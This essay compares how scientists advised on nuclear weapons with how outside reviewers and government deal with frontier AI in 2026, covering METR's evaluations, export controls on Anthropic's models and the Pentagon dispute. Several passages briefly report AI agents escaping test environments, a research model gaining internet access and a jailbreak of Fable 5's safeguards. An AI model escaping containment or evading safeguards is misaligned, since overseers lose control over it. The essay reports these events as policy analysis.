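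The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and academic cryptographers began attacking it almost at once. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and colleagues found that if they removed three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations, they could break it in seconds on an ordinary computer. By 1999 they had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. They did not break the full cipher or find a weakness planted by the NSA. Brickell and colleagues had been right about Skipjack, but the margin of safety was thinner than their wording suggested. They overstated it partly because the attack on 31 rounds used a technique that was not publicly known in 1993.

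METR spent more than twice as long at Anthropic as the panel spent on Skipjack, and it disclosed more about what it had to leave out. But cryptographers could settle the argument over Skipjack because the government released the design five years later and the cipher had not changed. Anthropic has set no date for releasing what it removed, and a model from 2026 will probably have few users left by 2031.

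## The speed of weapons development and of AI development

Findings about AI models go out of date much sooner than findings about a fixed cipher like Skipjack. The usual explanation, that AI moves faster than nuclear weapons did, is not enough, because advice can stay useful even when the technology changes quickly. Nuclear weapons changed extremely fast in their first fifteen years, and some of the advice that scientists gave about them held for decades.

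### From fission to missiles

Most of the dates below come from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* and from *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), an article by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory.

| Date | Event | Years since the discovery of fission |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Germany | 0 |
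| December 1942 | Fermi's group achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction | 4.0 |
| July 1945 | Los Alamos tests the first atomic bomb | 6.6 |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 10.7 |
| November 1952 | The United States tests Mike, its first full hydrogen bomb | 13.9 |
| March 1954 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb design suited to aircraft | 15.2 |
| October 1959 | The first American long-range missiles go on alert | 20.9 |

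Early nuclear weapons development moved at least as fast as AI development has. Los Alamos tested a bomb less than three years after the Army chose the laboratory's site, while a little over five years passed between Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT. Seven years after the first atomic bombs, the Mike test released about 1,000 times as much energy as they had. That averages to a doubling every nine months, although most of the gain came in one jump from fission to fusion.

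Building and deploying the weapons took much longer. The Air Force began its missile program in earnest in 1954 and first flew the Atlas in June 1957. In the spring of 1959, three missiles in a row exploded within three minutes of launch, according to the National Park Service. A fourth test succeeded in July, and three missiles went on alert in California that October. The number of land-based missiles on alert did not peak until 1978, at 1,237, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*.

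York used this delay to defend the scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He estimated that if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had still tested its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, American scientists would have matched it by April 1956 at the latest. He argued that a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because a country usually needs several years to turn a working prototype into a large number of weapons.

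The delay also helped advisers, because officials who read a report a year after a first test could still decide how many weapons to build. AI companies face little of this delay because a trained model is a file. A company with enough chips can copy it to thousands of computers and sell access to it the same day.

This difference may matter less than it seems. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, notes that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread. Officials may therefore have time to study how AI will affect employment or military power. They have much less time to find out whether a new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, because a single customer could do the damage.

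### An opinion in two days

Advisers were able to answer quickly even though the science was moving fast. Soon after the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers about a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949) met in Washington on October 29 and 30, questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officials, and dated its report October 30. The members could work this fast because they already knew the subject. This was their seventeenth meeting, each of them had held a leading post in a major wartime project, and scientists had been working on the theory of the weapon for seven years.

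The Committee wrote in its report that a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". This does not support critics' later accusation that it exaggerated the technical difficulties to support its moral objection. In a memorandum for Truman that November, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission put the minimum time at about three years. Mike exploded three years and two days after the date on the Committee's report.

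The Committee's judgment of the design held up less well. The Committee had assumed a bomb that needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors, to ignite the main fuel, and it could not tell whether such a bomb would do more damage per dollar than atomic bombs. A different design by Teller and Ulam removed most of those doubts in 1951. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer called the 1949 program "a tortured thing" and the new design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it.

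At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to make an atomic bomb. It tested one four years and six weeks after the first American test, but nearly all officials and members of Congress were surprised. York explained that many of them had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it.

### How long plutonium lasts

When JASON studied the aging of plutonium, its subject hardly changed. The core of an American warhead is a "pit", a piece of plutonium that ordinary explosives squeeze until it explodes. The United States stopped making pits in quantity when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989, and it stopped testing warheads in 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, needed to know how long the existing pits would work because that would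 affect how soon it needed a new factory. It told Los Alamos and Livermore to estimate the lifetimes by September 30, 2006, and asked JASON to check their work.

The public version of JASON's review is *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007). Thirteen people wrote it, including Dyson, who had worked on the Vietnam study forty years earlier. The laboratories briefed them from July 2004 to June 2006, and they held separate sessions on the old test data and the statistics.

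When a plutonium atom decays, it throws out a helium nucleus, which knocks other atoms out of place, and the helium collects in tiny bubbles. Much of this damage repairs itself. If decay changed only the metal's composition, the pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years. JASON needed to know whether the accumulated damage would make the metal swell, strengthen, or compress differently long before then.

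The laboratories compared old underground tests that had used pits of different ages. They also measured changes in plutonium from old pits and in plutonium they had aged artificially by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays far faster than the normal kind. Then they put those changes into computer simulations of an exploding warhead.

To turn the simulations into a lifetime, they compared a margin, M, with an uncertainty, U. The margin is how far the warhead's first stage exceeds the minimum yield needed to set off the second stage. The uncertainty is how far wrong that figure could be, and the warhead passes its yearly check only if M is larger than U. Suppose that the margin of a new pit is M₀, that its uncertainty is U₀, and that aging reduces the margin by S each year. If scientists know S exactly, the lifetime T is

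T = (M₀ − U₀) / S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pit starts with a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and loses 0.05 of margin a year. It lasts 6 / 0.05 = 120 years. If the estimate of the yearly loss could also be wrong by 0.05, the uncertainty grows as the pit ages. The lifetime then falls to 84 years, assuming the two errors are independent. Better research can therefore lengthen the lifetime that scientists will vouch for without any change in the metal. A pit that starts with a margin of only 5 lasts 20 years even if scientists understand aging perfectly. Hemley and colleagues advised that for such weapons the work was mainly to manage the margins and uncertainties that a new pit already had.

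JASON concluded that most types of plutonium pit had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" and that the others had remedies planned or under way. It found no sign that the plutonium was swelling. But the laboratories had measured the metal's strength only under slow pressure at ordinary temperatures, and nobody knew how well those results applied to an exploding warhead. The laboratories' own estimate of the minimum lifetime for most pits was 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates.

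The physical finding has held for two decades. JASON completed a new study in March 2026, and the NNSA released its summary in August. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that scientists began to see some effects of aging after 2010, but that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and the effects do not call present performance into question. The first study took two and a half years from the first briefing to the public summary, which did little harm because the pits aged by only that much in the meantime.

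It is harder to say how long the finding guided policy. When the summary appeared, the newsletter Secrecy News wrote that it weakened the case for developing new nuclear weapons. Los Alamos made only 31 pits between 2007 and 2011, and the government did not adopt a plan for large-scale production, at 80 pits a year, until 2018. That suggests about twelve years of influence, though the government may have put off a new factory for other reasons, including its cost.

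JASON also gave the new plan some support. In a short 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, it said that current assessments showed no impending problem. But it criticized the laboratories for not giving aging enough priority, and urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" because factories and expertise take a long time to rebuild. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency has partly relied on that letter to justify its plan, and suggests that the 2026 findings may complicate the argument. Because the letter was about insurance against a future problem, officials could draw different policies from the same physics.

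### How quickly AI findings expire

An evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, describes one model with one set of tools and instructions. A newer model, or the same model with better tools, may give a different result. For example, a trial by METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 abilities in one setting. Anyone who still relied on it in late 2026 would be badly misled about what AI was doing for programmers at Anthropic.

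Reviews of evaluations arrive even later. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research, covering models no stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its review in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report, which covered the models of mid-July, on November 5. Four days later, Anthropic released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

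METR's work at Anthropic from August to October produced the most careful estimate so far of how fast models are improving. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. It compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
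|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment of Anthropic | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The main figure means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. METR restricts the claim to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far it extends to ordinary work. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the guess is right, findings about models may go out of date even faster in 2027, since better models would speed up the research further. According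 to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

Estimates of the speed-up have also been rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only with the scores of unreleased models, which an outside committee would not have.

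Tests of AI models are also becoming less useful. When models score near the top of a test, it no longer separates a good model from a better one, and METR noted that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from public models that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A committee that spent months designing a test might find that new models already scored near the top by the time it was ready.

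### A summer study in 2026

JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium gives a realistic timeline for a summer study. Congress had wanted a full review, but the subject was too large for one summer, so JASON agreed to write a letter, dated November 23. The NNSA sent it to Congress on April 6, 2020. If JASON had agreed in mid-February 2026 to study what the most capable AI models could do, and had kept to the same timeline, its findings would be dated November 23, 2026, and would reach Congress on April 6, 2027.

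| Date | The study | The models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | JASON accepts the question | Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest model in Anthropic's risk report |
| Mid-June | Members begin six weeks of work | Anthropic's two most advanced models are off the market |
| Late September | Members revise their draft | Anthropic has just documented Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 28 | Officials review the text | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place in an independent ranking |
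| November 23 | JASON dates its letter | Claude Fable 5.2 leads, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| April 2027 | Congress receives the letter | Unknown |

The ranking is by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and its order for late November dates from the release of Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. The gap in June appears because the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models on June 12. The company restored them on July 1. JASON's members would have spent about the first two weeks of their study without the models they most needed to test.

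The letter came about nine months after the question. At METR's rate for Anthropic, the company's models would have improved in that time as much as they used to in about 18 months. At the rate of 1.4 for all developers, the figure is 13 months. By the time Congress received the letter, the figures would be about 26 months and 19 months. These calculations assume a constant rate, which is doubtful because the estimates have been rising.

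JASON's calendar was built around the academic year, and other reviewers have worked faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its findings a week later. Those twelve weeks were equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier pace. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI set up in October 2026, has 120 days, which is between seven and eight months at that rate. The General Advisory Committee gave its opinion in two days, but an opinion on AI produced that quickly would describe only that week's models and would require members who already knew them well.

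### Questions that can wait for a long study

Some important facts about AI, such as the supply of chips, change slowly enough for JASON's study schedule. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. So the factories that will supply chips two years from now are mostly built or under construction. A study could estimate their output and remain useful for a year or two, unless a war or new export controls interrupted production.

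Electricity supply also changes slowly. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took five years from grid connection request to operation. AI companies can avoid part of that wait by installing gas turbines beside their data centers, so a study would have to count turbine orders as well as grid connections.

How long security advice stays useful depends on the threat. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal the file that contains a trained model, including bribing employees and breaking into the building. Guarding against bribery and break-ins does not depend on how capable the model is, so advice on it could last for years. Advice about particular software flaws would expire quickly, because AI now finds such flaws much faster than people did.

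A company's organization can change in a day if the board dismisses the chief executive, but formal structures usually take longer to change. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to change its corporate form and completed the change in October 2025. Advisers could spend a summer finding out who at each company can stop a release, and whether the staff who test for danger report to the people who sell the product.

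These studies would help officials plan, but they would not show whether next month's model is dangerous. For that, a testing method would be of lasting use. The plutonium studies still compare margins with uncertainties, twenty years after JASON approved the approach. A method for testing AI would probably need more frequent revision, because the technology can change fundamentally. JASON's 2017 report on AI, for example, appeared a few months before Google published the transformer.

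### Can AI speed up the advisers?

Advisers can use AI to do their calculations, write test software and read large files, and METR has already used Anthropic's models to analyze Anthropic's own data. How much time this saves depends on how much of the advisers' work AI can't speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if researchers at AI companies spend half their time writing code and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model, partly because researchers can rearrange their work to make more use of the coding that AI has sped up.

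In the 2026 example, the study takes six of the forty weeks between the question and the letter. If AI did that work in an afternoon, JASON would date its letter in mid-October instead of late November, and by then Anthropic's models would still have made more progress than they used to make in a year. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the summer, revising the text and getting it approved, and officials could shorten those steps without AI.

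AI would help more if advisers wrote their tests in advance and had AI agents run them on each new model. JASON could then have reported on Claude Fable 5.2 within days of its release, though its members would have had to keep making the tests harder and check the agents' work by hand. They could have misjudged how much the agents were helping, as the developers in METR's trial did, and the best tool for testing a company's model may be another model from the same company.

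## Whether the government can act on the advice it gets

If JASON had issued an alarming report on Claude Fable 5.2 within days of its release, an official who believed it would still have needed some way to make Anthropic act on it. Presidents who took advice on nuclear weapons seldom faced that problem, because the government owned the weapons.

### What an owner could order

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Congress later let private companies own reactors and their fuel, but the government kept ownership of the weapons.

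An adviser therefore had to persuade one person. In the spring of 1958, PSAC told Eisenhower that a halt to nuclear tests would on balance favor the United States. Edward Teller, who had just become director of Livermore, campaigned against a halt. Eisenhower announced that August that he was willing to stop, and testing ended on October 31. Teller could still argue against the halt, but neither weapons laboratory held another full-scale test until September 1961, after the Soviet Union had started again.

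The government did not always act quickly on scientific advice, even about weapons programs it owned. The Air Force and its allies in Congress kept a project for a nuclear-powered bomber going for about fifteen years, at a cost of roughly $1 billion, although Eisenhower's scientists doubted that it would produce a useful aircraft. Kennedy canceled it in March 1961.

The government is a customer of frontier AI companies, and it could become their regulator if Congress passed a law. In 2026 the government tried several ways of influencing the companies without such a law.

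### Voluntary arrangements

A president can order federal officials to act, but he needs a statute to order a private company to do so. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" within 60 days. Companies could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, they could give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using secret tests of cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but dangerously good at biology would not qualify.

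Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized compulsory licensing, so a company that declined to take part would break no rule. He had little choice because, as a commentator in Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Companies do seem to be taking part. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had good reason to cooperate, because ten days after the order the same department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market. But this pressure lasts only as long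 as companies fear the department more than they mind the delay. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge what a company has agreed to, since the framework is secret.

In September 2026 the White House also obtained a one-page safety accord signed by Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump has called it "morally binding". Companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023, and a company that broke either set would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

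The Super Intelligence Force has the broader task of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and others affected by AI. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no statutory authority or budget. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They adopted a charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, though the leaders asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk.

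They also warned companies not to report incidents late, fix them poorly or avoid responsibility for them. The Force can't punish anyone, but its leaders have powers of their own. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Michael is building the system through which companies will report breaches and other incidents. Earlier in the year he wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic from its systems, which companies will probably remember when they decide how much to tell him.

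The members disagree on how much control they want. Curi reported that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had encouraged some oversight, while Michael worried that rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor argued that fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. A president could overrule any of them but would need a legal way to carry out his decision.

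### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used its power to notify a company by private letter that exporting a particular item now requires a license. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same day, presumably because it could not check each user's citizenship. Its other models stayed on sale.

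According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help in finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. MeriTalk reported that officials restored some users' access to Mythos 5 from June 27. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

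These events give good support to the view that the government already has enough power. Officials removed two of the world's most advanced products within a day, without going to Congress or a court, and got concessions before they relented. Kennedy needed months to end a bomber that never flew. If an adviser's warning can lead to such quick action, it matters little whether the government or a company owns the model.

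The legal basis for the withdrawal was doubtful, however, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military intelligence uses it feared. Under the export rules, a company also "exports" technology when it releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

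The government could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers, and Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But a skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the withdrawal. The controls ended a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

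The same reasoning suggests that access to the weights themselves probably does count as a release, so Commerce could have a stronger legal basis for barring foreign employees from working directly on a model. That might slow development more than a sales ban would, because American AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. It would be a crude measure, however, because it would exclude people based on their nationality rather than the risk of their work.

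The strongest criticism of the June decision, made in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, is that it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Apparently a report from Amazon about the jailbreak prompted it. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, but it also develops competing ones, so it was not a disinterested adviser. By then, customers had started to rely on the models. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court, so nobody could be sure that safety was the reason for the decision.

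The events of June showed that the government can stop an American company from selling a model, at least when the company complies instead of suing. They did not show that officials could order a company to run a test, change a training method or hand over its data. A scientific adviser would most often recommend measures like these, and Eisenhower could have ordered any of them at Livermore.

### A supplier's terms of use

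The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a disagreement over a contract. Anthropic's Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. Anthropic allowed many national security uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that attack without human intervention. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Pentagon officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

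Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, which might have forced Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, according to a discussion on a Lawfare podcast. He did not carry out the threat. Instead, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a vendor from contracts. The government typically reserves the label for foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts.

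| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it can cover | Defense Department | Potentially all federal agencies |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

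Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth had announced that no defense contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. But the government's lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

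The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny its use or disrupt it. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took the word to mean arranging or controlling skillfully, with no bad motive required. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model. They ruled that the law depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes them. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

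Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. This warning matters more for the government's power over AI, because the ruling cannot make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude but gives every other supplier a strong reason to comply.

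The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. Michael wrote that when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, it raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on versions "trapped in amber". A commander who depends on a product that its maker keeps revising has reason to care about the maker's views. But the Pentagon could have met this concern by choosing another supplier, without declaring Anthropic a risk to national security.

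On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and a week later 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

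AT&T could not have had this argument over Sandia, because it had no say in whether or where anyone used the weapons. If it had quit in protest, the laboratory would have carried on without it, as it did after AT&T left in 1993. Something similar happened at MIT, whose Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for the Navy's missiles. After protests against the laboratory, MIT announced in 1970 that it would part with it. The laboratory became independent in 1973 and went on designing missile guidance.

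When the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems, by contrast, Anthropic kept the model, the staff and the ability to improve it. Hegseth could not overrule Anthropic as Truman had overruled the General Advisory Committee on the hydrogen bomb, because Anthropic controlled the product. Advice to Hegseth about whether the company's restrictions were wise could have changed what the Pentagon bought, but not what Anthropic was willing to sell.

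### When the company decides

Scientists who advise on AI now sometimes have to persuade a company. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes it made. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before release.

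The government could not have ordered this pause with any of the powers it had used by then. The June framework covers models nearing release, and export controls limit who has access to them. OpenAI acted on its own, and it had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Someone who found a similar danger today would do better to contact OpenAI's head of safety than the president.

Kupor and other officials think this can work as a system. According to Curi, they expect securities law to attach severe consequences to outside audits that report directly to corporate boards. A board that ignored a written warning might later have to explain itself to shareholders in court. Publicly traded companies do face this risk, but securities law mainly protects investors from being misled. A company that accurately disclosed a danger and went ahead anyway might avoid liability to its shareholders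 and still endanger everyone else.

OpenAI also chose how long to stop and what would count as a reason to start again, and its pause did not bind its competitors. Eisenhower could negotiate a halt with the Soviet Union, which also stopped testing in late 1958. Companies have more trouble making such a deal, because an agreement among rivals to slow down might violate antitrust law, which Ferguson's FTC enforces. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Companies are therefore more likely to accept advice that delays them a few days, as OpenAI did, than advice that would end their lead.

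### A government-run project

The government could bring back a single owner by developing frontier AI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether it should exist.

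She suggests the president might not need to nationalize the companies. Under the Defense Production Act he can make companies accept contracts for national defense and direct scarce supplies to them. If the project took enough of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether he could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts. Using the Act against Anthropic would have been a much smaller step, and Hegseth's decision not to do so suggests that officials saw difficulties too.

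The best argument for a government project is that someone could act on warnings about every frontier model in the country. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency halt. A board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to block a new training run. Neither the General Advisory Committee nor PSAC had such a power.

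She also borrows CRITIC, a Cold War system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Security is another reason to involve the government, since a RAND study found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a constitutional argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He thought it reckless to leave superintelligence to a private chief executive when the country has an established chain of command for its most dangerous weapons.

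Critics worry about the same concentration of power. Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), argued that a single project would face fewer checks than several competing companies, and that China might speed up in response. Events in 2026 strengthen the first point. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it owned Claude, but an official running a government project would find it much harder to refuse the president.

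The project would also be difficult to build. Companies have already spent far more on AI data centers than the Manhattan Project cost, and the government would have to take over a thriving industry with a billion customers, which General Groves did not have to do. The government could compel companies to sign contracts but could not make their researchers stay, and many would leave if they were put on federal pay.

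A single owner can also reject advice, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. The commission proposed its program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the leaders of a project with that purpose would have little patience with scientists who recommended a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could do more harm to national security than leaving AI with private companies.

Civilian reactor licensing is another nuclear model Congress could choose. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission could then act on scientific advice about reactors it did not own, but it did not always do so. In June 1956 its reactor safety committee advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission issued a construction permit that August anyway, and in 1966 part of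 the reactor's fuel melted, though without harming the public. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on license applications, so that the Commission could no longer overrule its scientists in private.

A similar law for AI would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, since courts may treat software or its output as speech. To survive, the law would likely need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, none of which the June withdrawal had. Kupor's objection that legislation would soon be obsolete is weaker, because the 1954 Act left most technical details to the Commission, which could revise its rules as reactors changed.

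## Committees of outside scientists

The reactor safety committee that Congress made permanent in 1957 consisted of outside experts who served part-time, like the members of PSAC and JASON. In the summer of 2016 the Pentagon asked JASON how close researchers were to building a machine with general intelligence. JASON's answer is public and nearly ten years old, so anyone can compare it with what has happened since.

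### What the Pentagon asked JASON

Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, sponsored the study. His office asked four questions about artificial general intelligence. The first was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of any kind, and the second was whether they had made enough progress on reasoning and planning in uncertain surroundings. The third was whether they understood human social thinking well enough to build systems that people would trust. For the fourth, the office cited a 2015 open letter in which prominent scientists had warned about AI, and asked whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted.

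An appendix to JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lists the seventeen people who briefed the group over three days in June and July 2016: nine professors, seven officials from the Pentagon and other federal agencies, and Peter Norvig of Google. Nobody came from OpenAI, then six months old, or from DeepMind, the Google subsidiary whose program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Judging by their titles, none of the talks was mainly about language. All the briefings were unclassified, and JASON heard nothing about weapons under development, so its members' clearances gave them no advantage.

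### What JASON answered

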